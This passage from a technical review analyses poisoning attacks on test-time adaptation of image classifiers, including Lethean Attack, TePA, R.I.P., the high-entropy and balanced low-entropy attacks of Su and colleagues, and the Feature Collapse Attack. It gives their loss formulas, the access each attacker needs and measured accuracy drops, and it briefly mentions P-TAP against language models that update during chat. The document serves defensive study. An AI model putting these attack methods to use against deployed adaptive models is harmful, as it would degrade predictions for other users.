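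An attacker who wants to move the weights needs inputs that produce large gradients. A common statement is that these are high-entropy inputs, the ones the model is unsure about. For entropy minimization this is only partly right, as a model with two classes shows. Let $p$ be the probability of the first class and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its logit, the score that the network computes before turning it into a probability. The entropy is

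$$H = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $-z$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Therefore

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ the logit $z$ is zero, so the gradient is zero. The gradient also approaches zero for very confident predictions, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $z$ grows. It is largest where $z(2p-1)=1$, which gives $z \approx 1.54$ and $p \approx 0.82$. Hard pseudo-labeling instead uses the loss $-\log p$ for the leading class, and the size of its gradient is $1-p$.

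| Probability of the leading class | Entropy | Gradient size, entropy loss | Gradient size, hard pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.097 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.178 | 0.3 |
| 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.224 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.198 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The common statement that more uncertainty means a larger update is right for hard pseudo-labels. For TENT with two classes, it is right only while the more likely class has a probability above about 0.82. Below that, more uncertainty means a smaller update. With more than two classes, the gradient for the logit of class $k$ is $-p_k(\log p_k + H)$, which is also zero when all classes are equally probable.

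A descent step raises $z$ when $z$ is positive and lowers it when $z$ is negative, so it strengthens whichever class is already ahead. Judged by the size of $dH/dz$, the most harmful input is one that the model misclassifies with about 80% confidence. This measure is incomplete because the gradient for a weight is $dH/dz$ multiplied by the sensitivity of $z$ to that weight, so an input with unusual activations can have a larger effect than its confidence suggests.

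Park and colleagues generated malicious images to attack batch statistics. These images clustered at low entropy and had small gradients, so they may do little to the weights that persist. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) says that high-confidence predictions mainly drive updates and model collapse, in which a model assigns nearly every input to a few classes. Under a plain entropy loss, this can be true of moderately confident predictions, but a nearly certain prediction contributes very little to any single step.

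### The Lethean Attack on test-time training

*Lethean Attack* (Perry, 2020), the earliest accumulating attack, did not use class predictions. It targeted test-time training (TTT), which adapts a network by training it on a second task whose labels can be generated automatically. The network has two outputs that share most of their layers. One predicts the image's class, and the other predicts whether the image has been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. For each test image, TTT makes all four rotated copies, computes the network's loss on predicting their angles, takes one gradient step on that loss, and then predicts the class. In the online version, the updated weights carry over to the next image.

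Practice on rotations helps classification only if the two losses pull the shared weights in a similar direction. With $\ell_m$ for the classification loss and $\ell_s$ for the rotation loss, the condition is

$$\langle \nabla \ell_m,\ \nabla \ell_s\rangle > 0.$$

TTT's developers proved that a small enough step on the self-supervised loss also lowers the classification loss if the two losses' gradients have a positive inner product and the classification loss is convex and smooth. Perry looked for images that make the inner product negative. The theorem suggests this attack but doesn't guarantee that it will work, because deep networks do not have convex losses.

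Perry made the malicious images simply by rotating random CIFAR-10 training images by 90°, 180° or 270° before submitting them. TTT assumes that every image it receives is upright, so it assigned the wrong angle to all four rotated copies it made of each one. The attacker could therefore cause false labels through the choice of image, without being able to supply labels directly.

Perry trained an 18-layer network to an accuracy of 90.2%, then submitted images to it one at a time and tested it every 50 steps. A few dozen malicious images caused heavy damage, and after about 1,000, accuracy had fallen to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. In separate sequences, images of random pixels had no effect, while images with severe Gaussian noise or the kind of perturbation used in evasion attacks made the network forget more slowly and never completely. The network used group normalization,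 which normalizes each image by itself, so all of this damage came from changes to the weights.

The attacker did not need those weights, only knowledge of the rotation task and some training images. But no benign images arrived between the malicious ones, so the network had no chance to recover. TTT can also skip images the network is already confident about, which slowed the attack in Perry's preliminary tests but did not prevent it.

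### TePA: malicious inputs made on a surrogate model

Cong, He and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to four adaptation methods in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. Their attack, TePA, is indiscriminate. The attacker knows less than a grey-box attacker. They know which adaptation method the operator uses and have images similar to the training data, but they don't know the target's architecture or weights, see none of its outputs, and can't control when the malicious inputs arrive.

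The attacker first trains a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the target. The targets were 18-layer and 50-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Cong and colleagues trained the surrogates on small ImageNet images that did not overlap with the targets' training data. Against TENT and RPL, whose loss is less sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels, the surrogate was VGG-11, a shallower relative of VGG-19. The attacker then perturbs ordinary images to produce a high adaptation loss on the surrogate, and relies on the perturbation having a similar effect on the target. To make this transfer more likely, the attacker randomly resizes the image between gradient steps so that the perturbation doesn't depend on fine details of the surrogate. The default perturbation budget was 32/255, and smaller budgets did less damage.

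The loss depends on the method under attack:

- Against TTT, the attacker looks for one perturbation that makes the surrogate misjudge the angle of the image in all four rotations.
- Against TENT and RPL, the attacker maximizes the entropy of the surrogate's prediction over 200 steps.
- Against DUA, the attacker just adds Gaussian noise to an image and needs no surrogate.

DUA leaves the weights alone and keeps a running average of the normalization statistics, which it updates with one image at a time. Its damage therefore persists in the statistics. These are among the largest effects that Cong and colleagues report:

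| Method | Images used to test accuracy | Malicious inputs | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUA | CIFAR-100, uncorrupted | 10 images | 34.4 points (76.2% to 41.8%) |
| TTT | CIFAR-10, glass blur | 100 images | 36.9 points (to 27.0%) |
| TENT | CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 40 batches of 200 images | 15.2 points |
| RPL | CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 40 batches of 200 images | 12.6 points (81.3% to 68.7%) |

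The paper's best-known result is the fall from 76.20% to 41.83% after 10 inputs. Its introduction attributes this to TTT, but the detailed results list it under DUA. DUA's settings explain why so few images were enough. In a fresh model, the first image has a weight of about 10% in the running average, and this weight declines with each further image toward a floor of 0.5%. Ten malicious images therefore account for about 55% of the running mean if they arrive first, as in the reported result, but only about 5% if the model has been in use for a long time.

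TENT and RPL were much harder to damage than TTT. An attack of 8,000 malicious images, with no benign ones in between, affected them less than 100 images affected TTT. Cong and colleagues point out that TTT updates its whole feature extractor, while the other methods change only batch-normalization layers. After the attack, RPL still had 68.7% accuracy on images with altered contrast, compared with at most 24.9% for the unadapted CIFAR-10 networks. Both methods recomputed the mean and variance on the test images, which preserved most of the benefit of adaptation despite the attack.

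Maximum entropy is also a questionable goal for an attack on TENT. By the calculation above, an input would produce no update if the target assigned equal probability to every class. The attack probably works because inputs that maximize the surrogate's entropy do not exactly maximize the target's. Inputs designed to produce wrong predictions with moderate confidence might do more damage than these figures show.

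TePA is weaker when benign inputs are mixed with the malicious ones. When each input to the TTT model had a 50% chance of being malicious, accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images was 88.5%, compared with 93.4% without an attack. With a 20% chance, TENT's accuracy fell by 2.9 points on uncorrupted images and 11.6 points on images with altered contrast. Benign inputs that arrive before the attack give little protection, though. After 5,000 benign images had raised TTT's accuracy by 8.5 points, 100 malicious images lowered it by 22.6 points.

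Benign data that arrives after an attack can largely undo it. Cong and colleagues gave DUA either 50 or 500 malicious images, followed by 500 benign images with glass blur. Its accuracy on glass-blurred images was about 66% in both cases, close to normal. When the 500 benign images came before the 500 malicious ones, accuracy was 44.4%. At DUA's minimum weight of 0.5% per image, 500 images replace about 92% of the running average, so the most recent images determine the result. The other three methods followed the same general trend. Cong and colleagues concede that the attacked models inevitably recover, but add that a temporary loss of accuracy can still cause a safety incident. Su and colleagues list the order of attack, which made a difference of about 22 percentage points for DUA, among the assumptions that can make the risk look larger than it is.

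### R.I.P.: resubmitting the model's own mistakes

*R.I.P.* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024), short for "reusing of incorrect predictions", describes an attack that does not require altering images. The attacker picks a victim class, say dogs, and submits labeled photographs of dogs. When the model misclassifies one, the attacker submits it again in later batches. Each time, the model uses its own wrong answer as a pseudo-label and becomes more confident in it.

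Many recent methods make this worse by training on randomly altered copies of each image, which is called augmentation. If the model has mistaken a dog for a cat, training on the copies teaches it to label similar images "cat" as well. The boundary between the classes moves further into the region of dogs, so the model misclassifies more dogs, which the attacker can then resubmit. Hoang and colleagues simulated this with two bell-shaped groups of points on a line. Over 120 steps, the model collapsed only when the attacker chose the misclassified points and the method also augmented them. Without augmentation, the boundary moved, but the model still predicted both classes.

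The attacker in R.I.P. needs only the predicted labels. R.I.P. differs from TePA in that it needs no surrogate model, no perturbed pixels and no knowledge of the adaptation method. Hoang and colleagues call R.I.P. the first black-box attack on TTA and class TePA as white-box, but TePA's attacker never sees the target's weights.

They attacked seven methods for long streams with images corrupted by impulse noise, using 500 batches of 64. For each method they averaged the error rate over all classes, over the whole attack, and over ten choices of victim class:

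| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, R.I.P. | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, R.I.P. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72.9% | 72.9% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| CoTTA | 31.1% | 34.2% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| EATA | 29.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 42.5% |
| RMT | 28.7% | 35.0% | 33.7% | 41.6% |
| ROID | 28.4% | 37.2% | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| PeTTA | 33.9% | 47.0% | 36.3% | 46.2% |
| TRIBE | 45.4% | 55.0% | 36.1% | 56.9% |
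| RoTTA | 44.9% | 58.7% | 37.5% | 53.5% |

Every method under attack still did better than no adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, but every one did worse on CIFAR-100-C. The damage on CIFAR-100-C extended beyond the victim class, because misclassifying every image in one class out of 100 can raise the average error rate by only one point. The attack was weaker on ImageNet-C, where it raised error rates by at most 7.4 points and EATA's by almost nothing.

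Augmentation evidently helps the attacker but isn't necessary. In Hoang and colleagues' tests on a simple baseline method, losses that didn't use augmented copies resisted the attack, and stronger augmentation made it more harmful. They conclude that the attack can succeed only against methods that use augmentation. But EATA doesn't train on augmented copies, and the attack raised its error rate on CIFAR-100-C by 13 points, a larger increase than for RMT or PeTTA.

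The design does not rule out another cause of the damage. A batch of resubmitted mistakes contains only one true class, and TTA methods can fail on such batches even without an attack. A comparison with correctly classified images of the same class would show how much of the damage comes from the mistakes themselves.

According to Hoang and colleagues, a collapsed model cannot recover, and the operator can only restore the original weights. This seems to contradict the recovery that Cong and colleagues saw, but TePA had lowered accuracy without necessarily making the model ignore whole classes. The entropy gradient may explain why collapse is harder to undo. Once the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to the wrong class, the gradient is about 3% of its maximum and still points toward that class. This explanation is plausible but unmeasured, because Hoang and colleagues tracked the error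 rate during the attack and did not report how later benign traffic would affect the model. They also acknowledge that the attacker has to collect labeled images and occupy the stream for a long time. In this case, the attacker made 32,000 submissions and filled every batch.

The more recent *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* steers the sequence of updates toward targeted errors instead of general damage. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) attacks language models that update their weights from the user's queries during a chat session. Its attack, P-TAP, uses only queries and succeeded more often when the model updated its weights than in matched sessions without updates. Most of the increase disappeared when the model answered the same queries but updated on unrelated text. This comparison separates the effect of the updates from that of the conversation. The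 image studies seldom isolate the effect of updates as cleanly.

### Would frequent resets remove the threat?

An operator can erase accumulated damage by restoring the original weights, and an attacker who can submit inputs only occasionally may lose all progress between submissions. Whether resetting removes the threat depends on how often the operator does it and how quickly the attack works.

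*RDumb* (2023) introduced periodic resets for models that deteriorate on long streams even without an attacker. It applies ETA and restores all the weights after a fixed number of batches. The paper tried intervals from 125 to 2,000 batches, and later comparisons use 1,000, which leaves time for every attack described here, since even R.I.P. ran for only 500. TePA's attack on TENT took 40 batches, so it would fit into an interval of 125. Resets at these intervals limit how long the damage lasts, but the attacker can begin again as soon as the operator restores the weights.

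A reset can even help the attacker. The strongest attacks on shared statistics require the model's current weights, and if the original weights are public, a reset returns the model to weights the attacker can obtain. If the operator also restarts DUA's schedule for weighting new images, the next ten images again supply more than half of its running mean.

Resetting after every batch, or after every image for TTT, stops accumulation but not attacks within a batch. It lowers TENT's accuracy only a little on short benchmarks, where TeBN alone gains nearly as much. It lowers TTT's accuracy more, because TTT gives up what it gained from earlier images. In experiments by Cong and colleagues, TTT's accuracy on foggy images was 73.9% before it had seen any other foggy images and 81.9% after 1,000 of them. On images with altered contrast, its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.4%.

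On very long streams, periodic resets often help accuracy more than they hurt it. Lim and colleagues tested them on a benchmark of gradually changing corruptions, with about 7.5 million images per stream and three levels of difficulty. Without resets, ETA's accuracy was 43.2% on the easy level, 19.0% on the medium level and 0.3% on the hard level, where the model had collapsed. With resets every 1,000 batches, its accuracy was 49.5%, 39.4% and 9.8%. For ROID, which is more stable, the same resets lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the easy level and 0.4 on the medium level, and raised it by 2.9 on the hard level.

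These averages don't show how sharply accuracy can drop right after a reset. Lim and colleagues compared the ten batches before each reset with the ten after it. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 points, while the others raised it by an average of 4.32. These figures imply an average immediate loss of about two points per reset. After a harmful reset, the model needed an average of 214 batches to return to its earlier accuracy. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also found sharp drops after resets and argues that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case. An earlier paper by the R.I.P. team, *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023), found that its own method, PeTTA, beat periodic resets at every frequency tested. However, PeTTA is also one of the methods that R.I.P. damaged most on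 CIFAR-10-C, so a method that is stable on benign streams may still be vulnerable to an attacker.

Resets also discard knowledge that would be useful when old conditions return. Another test by Lim and colleagues cycled through the same four corruptions 20 times. Without resets, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% in the first round to 38.0% in the last, and averaged 38.0% over all 20 rounds. With periodic resets, it was 35.6% in the first round and 35.8% in the last, and averaged 37.2%. Lim and colleagues' alternative resets only when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, and then restores mainly the layers near the output. It reached 43.0% in the last round but took 0.200 seconds per batch instead of 0.125. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also triggers resets by measuring drift in the predictions, and gained two to three points over fixed resets on streams of a million images.

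Both methods use the model's predictions on incoming data to decide when to reset, and an attacker can influence those predictions. Someone who submits many images of one class could trigger repeated resets and deny other users the benefit of adaptation. An attacker could also try to shift the predictions slowly enough to avoid triggering a reset, since the threshold of Lim and colleagues is a running average of past concentration. Their trigger worked well in tests on streams with unbalanced classes, but they did not test it against inputs chosen to manipulate it.

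## Attacks without the current weights, the labels or other users' inputs

The strongest attacks described so far assume access that few people outside the operator's staff could have. Two papers at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations examined how dangerous attackers are with less access. Su and colleagues concluded that TTA methods are more robust than earlier studies had suggested. Rifat and colleagues designed an attack that does about as much damage without labels as the earlier attack did with them. These results seem to conflict mostly because the two groups attacked different methods, measured different predictions and gave the attacker different access.

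### What each attack assumes

| Attack | Weights the attacker knows | Sees other users' inputs | Correct labels the attacker needs | Where the damage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution Invading Attack (indiscriminate) | Current | Yes | Those of other users' inputs | Same batch |
| TePA | None | No | Those of a similar dataset, to train a surrogate | Later inputs |
| R.I.P. | None | No | Those of the attacker's own inputs | Later inputs |
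| Attacks by Su and colleagues | Original | No | Those of the attacker's own inputs | Later inputs |
| Feature Collapse Attack | Current (original in one test) | Yes | None | Same batch |
| Trigger-based attack | Original | No | None | Same batch |

An attack on the same batch requires the malicious images to arrive together with the victim's. An attack on later inputs can affect users in any later batch, but it usually requires many more images.

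The usual terms for attacker knowledge don't capture these differences well. Hoang and colleagues class TePA as white-box, Su and colleagues as grey-box and Rifat and colleagues as black-box. Black-box is the closest of the three. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, the source of the trigger-based attack, lists the Feature Collapse Attack as needing no access to other users' data. This appears to be a mistake, because the attacker's loss is a sum over the features of other users' images.

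Su and colleagues also object to TePA's timing, because in its main experiments the attacker sends all the malicious images before the model has adapted to any benign ones. The objection doesn't apply to the tests in which Cong and colleagues mixed malicious and benign images. An early attack is also more realistic if the operator periodically restores the original weights.

### Copying the current model from its answers

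Su and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker may know the architecture and the original weights, for instance because the operator started from a public model, but not the adapted weights. They cannot see other users' inputs. They attack while the model is serving those users, and every image they submit, altered or not, counts toward their budget.

The last condition rules out the usual attack on a hidden model, which is to submit many slightly different versions of an image and estimate a gradient from the outputs. The estimate would be unreliable anyway, because an adapting model changes with each query, so successive outputs come from different models.

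The attacker instead keeps a surrogate on their own computer. It starts as a copy of the original model and follows the server's changes. Whenever the attacker submits a malicious batch, the server returns its class probabilities, $p_t(x)$, for each image. The attacker then trains the surrogate, whose own probabilities are $\hat p_t(x)$, to reproduce them by minimizing

$$L_{\text{dist}} = \frac{1}{2|B_{\text{mal}}|}\sum_{x\in B_{\text{mal}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(x)\,\|\,\hat p_t(x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p_t(x)\,\|\,p_t(x)\big)\Big].$$

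Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The first term penalizes the surrogate for giving a low probability to a class that the server's model gives a high probability, and the second penalizes it for the reverse. After ten gradient steps on this loss, the attacker uses the surrogate to prepare the next malicious batch. Benign batches may reach the server in the meantime, so the surrogate is usually slightly out of date.

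This copy is nearly as useful as the real weights. On CIFAR-10-C, Su and colleagues' high-entropy attack, explained below, gave TENT an error rate of 73.9% with the surrogate, 73.6% with the server's current weights and 37.3% with the original weights. Their balanced low-entropy attack gave EATA error rates of 45.2%, 52.3% and 23.3%, in the same order. Keeping the current weights secret therefore protects the operator very little if the service returns full class probabilities. A service that returned only the most probable label would withhold the probabilities that this loss compares. Whether labels alone would be enough to train a useful surrogate remains untested.

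### Malicious images with ordinary features

Su and colleagues found that an attacker who can't see other users' images wastes effort by using some of their own as stand-ins. The attacker would mix clean and malicious images in a simulated batch and adjust the malicious ones until the surrogate misclassifies the clean ones. In the simulation, the malicious images can succeed just by distorting the batch's mean and variance, and that distortion doesn't carry over to other batches. In the attack Su and colleagues describe, whole malicious batches are inserted between benign ones, so only lasting changes to the model affect other users' images. The stand-ins would also use up half of the attacker's budget.

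Su and colleagues therefore dropped the stand-ins and optimized each malicious image so that the surrogate would misclassify it. When the server trains its model on the model's own wrong prediction, the model should learn to make the same mistake on benign images with similar features. But ordinary attack losses push the features of malicious images far from those of benign ones, so the model may not repeat the mistake on benign images.

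To prevent this, the attacker adds a penalty. At each position in an image, a network layer produces a vector with one activation per channel. For the clean image $x$, let $\mu^l$ and $\Sigma^l$ be the mean and covariance of these vectors just before normalization layer $l$, and let $\tilde\mu^l$ and $\tilde\Sigma^l$ be the same quantities for its altered version $\tilde x$. With $L$ such layers, the attacker minimizes

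$$L_{\text{attack}}(\tilde x)+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lambda_l\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu^l,\Sigma^l)\,\|\,\mathcal N(\tilde\mu^l,\tilde\Sigma^l)\big),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is a normal distribution. Each weight $\lambda_l$ starts at zero and grows in proportion to the divergence at its layer, so the penalty tightens most where the altered image has drifted furthest. The attacker takes 40 optimization steps on the surrogate, and the server sees only the finished image.

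Su and colleagues justify the penalty with learning theory. If malicious and benign images have the same distribution, the average attack loss on one group should be close to that on the other. Taken literally, this argument would rule out the attack, because an altered image that matched its clean version at every layer would receive the same label. The attack is possible because the penalty compares only means and covariances and does not constrain the final features.

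The experimental evidence is more convincing. With the balanced low-entropy loss on CIFAR-10-C, adding the penalty raised TENT's error rate from 20.2% to 54.1% and EATA's from 20.2% to 45.2%. The penalty hardly changed TENT's error rate under the high-entropy attack, which was already 72.8% without it. But on CIFAR-100-C, it raised SAR's error rate under that attack from 31.7% to 56.1%.

### High-entropy and balanced low-entropy attacks

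The term $L_{\text{attack}}$ determines what kind of mistake the server learns. TePA maximizes the entropy of the prediction, but an uncertain prediction can still favor the correct class, and training on it then does no harm. The high-entropy attack of Su and colleagues removes this possibility. For an image with correct label $y$ and $K$ classes, its loss is

$$L_{\text{high}}(\tilde x) = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log \hat p(k\mid\tilde x),$$

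which is lowest when the correct class has zero probability and all the others are equally likely.

The entropy gradient given earlier, $-p_k(\log p_k+H)$, shows how this differs from maximizing entropy. Suppose there are ten classes, and the correct one has a probability of 1% while each of the others has 11%. The entropy is 2.23. The gradient is 0.024 for the correct class and −0.003 for each of the others, so a step that lowers the entropy is small, but it makes the correct class even less likely and the others more likely. If all ten probabilities were exactly equal, which maximizes the entropy, the gradient would be zero and there would be no step.

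A server can defend against such inputs by ignoring uncertain predictions, as EATA does. The balanced low-entropy attack is therefore designed to produce confident mistakes. Maximizing the ordinary classification loss is the simplest way to get them, but it tends to push most images into whichever wrong class the model already favors. The model may then collapse onto that class, which would be an obvious failure. Methods such as EATA and ROID also give less weight to inputs from classes they have predicted often, so many identical mistakes would have less influence.

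To avoid this concentration, the attacker keeps a running table of the probability that images of each class receive for every other class. From this table they derive a one-to-one assignment $m$, which gives each class a different wrong class and favors pairs that the model already tends to confuse. Dogs might go to cats, cats to deer and deer to horses. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{low}}(\tilde x) = -\log \hat p\big(m(y)\mid \tilde x\big).$$

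If the attacker's images are evenly spread over the classes, the wrong predictions are too. Standard algorithms can find the best one-to-one assignment exactly, but the code printed in Su and colleagues' paper uses a faster procedure that repeatedly takes the strongest remaining pair and may miss the best assignment.

Both losses use correct labels, but only those of the attacker's own images, which an attacker can choose from any labeled collection.

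### The effect on later users

In the main tests, the model passed through the corruptions at severity 5. The attacker supplied half of all images and could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, or about 77/255. Su and colleagues also adapted two earlier attacks to their conditions. The table gives the error rate on benign images for CIFAR-10-C, where the unadapted model has an error rate of 43.8%:

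| Method | No attack | Distribution Invading Attack, adapted | TePA, adapted | Balanced low-entropy | High-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% | 17.5% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 17.0% |

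TENT and RPL, which train on every input, ended up far worse than the unadapted model. EATA resisted the high-entropy attack better than they did, but the balanced low-entropy attack raised its error rate slightly above the unadapted model's. CoTTA and ROID kept nearly all of their advantage over the unadapted model. Even when the attacker concentrated the malicious batches in a short period, their error rates rose no higher than 20.9% and 20.1%.

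The adapted version of the Distribution Invading Attack did little damage to any method except TENT, but it was tested under unfavorable conditions. It used the original weights and stand-ins, and its malicious images were in separate batches, so they couldn't exploit shared statistics as the attack was designed to do. Adding the surrogate and the feature penalty raised its effect on TENT by only one percentage point. These weak results concern the attack's effect on later batches, so they don't contradict the high success rates that Wu and colleagues measured within a batch.

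On CIFAR-100-C, TENT did worse than the unadapted model even without an attack, with an error rate of 60.3% compared with 46.2%. The high-entropy attack raised TENT's error rate to 92.1%. It also made EATA and SAR worse than the unadapted model, at 47.3% and 56.1%, while CoTTA and ROID stayed below 33%. One older attack, designed to spoil training data, reduced TENT's error rate to 33.9%. Su and colleagues don't explain why, but the attack pushes each malicious image toward the next class in the list, which may have kept TENT from collapsing onto a few classes.

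On ImageNet-C, the unadapted model misclassifies 82.1% of the images, and every adaptation method still had a lower error rate than this when attacked. The high-entropy attack raised TENT's error rate from 63.5% to 78.0% and SAR's from 61.3% to 72.6%. The strongest attack on the other two methods, which were the most stable, was a standard evasion loss rather than either of the two new losses. The evasion loss only tries to make the model misclassify the malicious image. It raised CoTTA's error rate from 63.0% to 68.8% and ROID's from 53.4% to 59.9%.

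Few attackers could supply half of a busy service's traffic. Su and colleagues repeated some of the CIFAR-10-C tests with smaller shares:

| Method and attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, high-entropy | 39.2% | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| TENT, balanced low-entropy | 22.4% | 27.6% | 54.1% |
| EATA, balanced low-entropy | 22.2% | 28.3% | 45.2% |
| SAR, balanced low-entropy | 19.9% | 21.3% | 26.8% |

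With 10% malicious images, TENT's error rate almost doubled, but all three methods still did better than the unadapted model. With 20%, only TENT did worse than the unadapted model. The permitted pixel changes were nearly ten times as large as the 8/255 that many studies allow. Su and colleagues suggest that a person might still overlook these changes because the severe corruption hides them.

### Attacking a batch without its labels

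Rifat and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the current weights and sees the whole batch but lacks the correct labels. When they ran the Distribution Invading Attack using the model's predictions as labels (pseudo-labels), it had almost no effect. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, TeBN's error rate rose from 20.0% to 34.1% with correct labels but only to 21.0% with pseudo-labels.

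This large difference is surprising, since about 80% of the pseudo-labels are correct. Rifat and colleagues attribute it to errors in the predictions. It may also arise because the attack mostly changes the predictions for images near a class boundary, which are easy to change but were often wrong to begin with. An attacker who can view the photographs could label many of them by hand or with a better classifier, given enough time. The criticism doesn't apply to the plain targeted attack, which needs no correct labels.

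Their alternative, the Feature Collapse Attack, uses the arrangement of features in the network's last layer before classification. It relies on neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, the features of all images in a class converge to the class mean, the class means become equally distant from the overall mean, and the classifier in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean. An attacker who knows this can disrupt the arrangement without knowing which class is correct.

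Let $h_i$ be the last-layer features of benign image $i$ before adaptation and $h_i'$ its features after the model has adapted to the batch. Let $\mu_{\hat c(i)}$ be the mean features of the benign and malicious images that the model assigns to the same class, $\mu_G$ the mean for the batch, $p_i$ the probability of the predicted class, and $d$ a distance based on the angle between two vectors. The attacker adjusts the malicious images to maximize

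$$L=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{benign}}\Big[d\big(h_i,\mu_{\hat c(i)}\big)-d\big(h_i,\mu_G\big)+p_i\,d\big(h_i,h_i'\big)\Big].$$

- The nearest-centroid term, $d(h_i,\mu_{\hat c(i)})$, rewards moving an image away from the mean of its predicted class, where the classifier is most likely to keep its label.
- The feature-collapse term, $-d(h_i,\mu_G)$, rewards moving all images toward the overall mean, where the classes overlap. It helps when a batch has too few images of a class to give a reliable class mean.
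- The feature-scattering term, $p_i\,d(h_i,h_i')$, rewards changing an image's features as much as possible through adaptation. The factor $p_i$ gives more weight to confident predictions, which are more often correct and so have more to lose.

Rifat and colleagues derive these terms by splitting the total risk into two parts. The first is the probability that a prediction is already wrong. The second is the probability that it is right, multiplied by the probability that a small perturbation can change it. Their proof replaces the average of a product with a product of averages, which is valid only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. They are probably correlated, because a prediction that is easy to change is also less likely to be right, so the formula is better read as motivation for the loss than as a derivation.

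The loss works well in practice. The attacker runs 100 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 8/255, simulating the server's adaptation at each step. The table gives error rates for TeBN with 40 malicious images out of 200. The CIFAR results average over all five severity levels, and the ImageNet-C results are for severity 3.

| Dataset | No attack | Distribution Invading Attack, pseudo-labels | Distribution Invading Attack, correct labels | Feature Collapse Attack |
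|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.0% | 21.0% | 34.1% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.4% | 52.2% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 43.8% | 46.3% | 51.5% | 51.1% |

The attack without labels did more damage than the earlier attack with labels on CIFAR-10-C, and about the same damage on the other two datasets. Rifat and colleagues suggest that their attack loses some of its advantage when there are more classes because the assumptions of neural collapse then hold less well.

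Most of the effect comes from feature scattering. On CIFAR-10-C, feature scattering alone raised TeBN's error rate to 34.3%, compared with 21.2% for the nearest-centroid term alone and 23.2% for the feature-collapse term alone. An attacker who only tries to disturb everyone's features as much as possible therefore does as well as one who has the correct labels. The error rate rose with the number of malicious images, from 25.1% with 10 to 49.8% with 80.

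On ImageNet-C, 40 malicious images with pixel changes limited to 8/255 raised TeBN's error rate by less than eight percentage points, even with correct labels. Wu and colleagues reported an increase of 31 points from 20 malicious images without such a limit, so the limit evidently protects other users of this network considerably. Network design also affects the damage. When Rifat and colleagues used MobileNet-v2, a smaller network made for mobile devices, the Feature Collapse Attack raised TeBN's error rate on ImageNet-C from 54.2% to 71.4%.

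They also tried a grey-box version in which the attacker has only the original weights. The attack became slightly weaker:

| Dataset | Method | No attack | Current weights | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | TeBN | 20.0% | 38.9% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | TENT | 19.7% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | EATA | 23.1% | 40.2% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | TENT | 49.4% | 62.2% | 60.0% |
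| ImageNet-C | TENT | 42.3% | 50.6% | 48.6% |

TeBN never changes the weights, so attacks using the current and the original weights should produce the same error rate, but the reported rates differ by almost three percentage points. Either the two experiments differed in some other way or the results vary this much by chance. Not knowing the current weights therefore weakens the attack by an uncertain amount, though probably a small one if the attack targets shared statistics. The grey-box attacker still sees every benign image.

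### Is the risk overstated?

Su and colleagues and Rifat and colleagues both attacked TENT, EATA and SAR on CIFAR-10-C. The figures below are error rates on benign images, with the stronger of the two new attacks by Su and colleagues in each row:

| Method | Later batches: no attack | Later batches: attacked | Same batch: no attack | Same batch: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% | 19.7% | 38.0% |
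| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 40.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 19.7% | 37.3% |

The studies used different networks and gave the attacker different resources, so the pattern across methods is more informative than the sizes of the increases, which aren't directly comparable. The Feature Collapse Attack raised the error rate by 17 to 19 percentage points for all five methods that Rifat and colleagues tested. One of them, TeBN, doesn't update weights, so the attack must work mostly through shared statistics, and how a method updates its weights hardly matters. The attacks by Su and colleagues depend on weight updates, so the increase in error rate varied between methods, from about 2 to 54 points.

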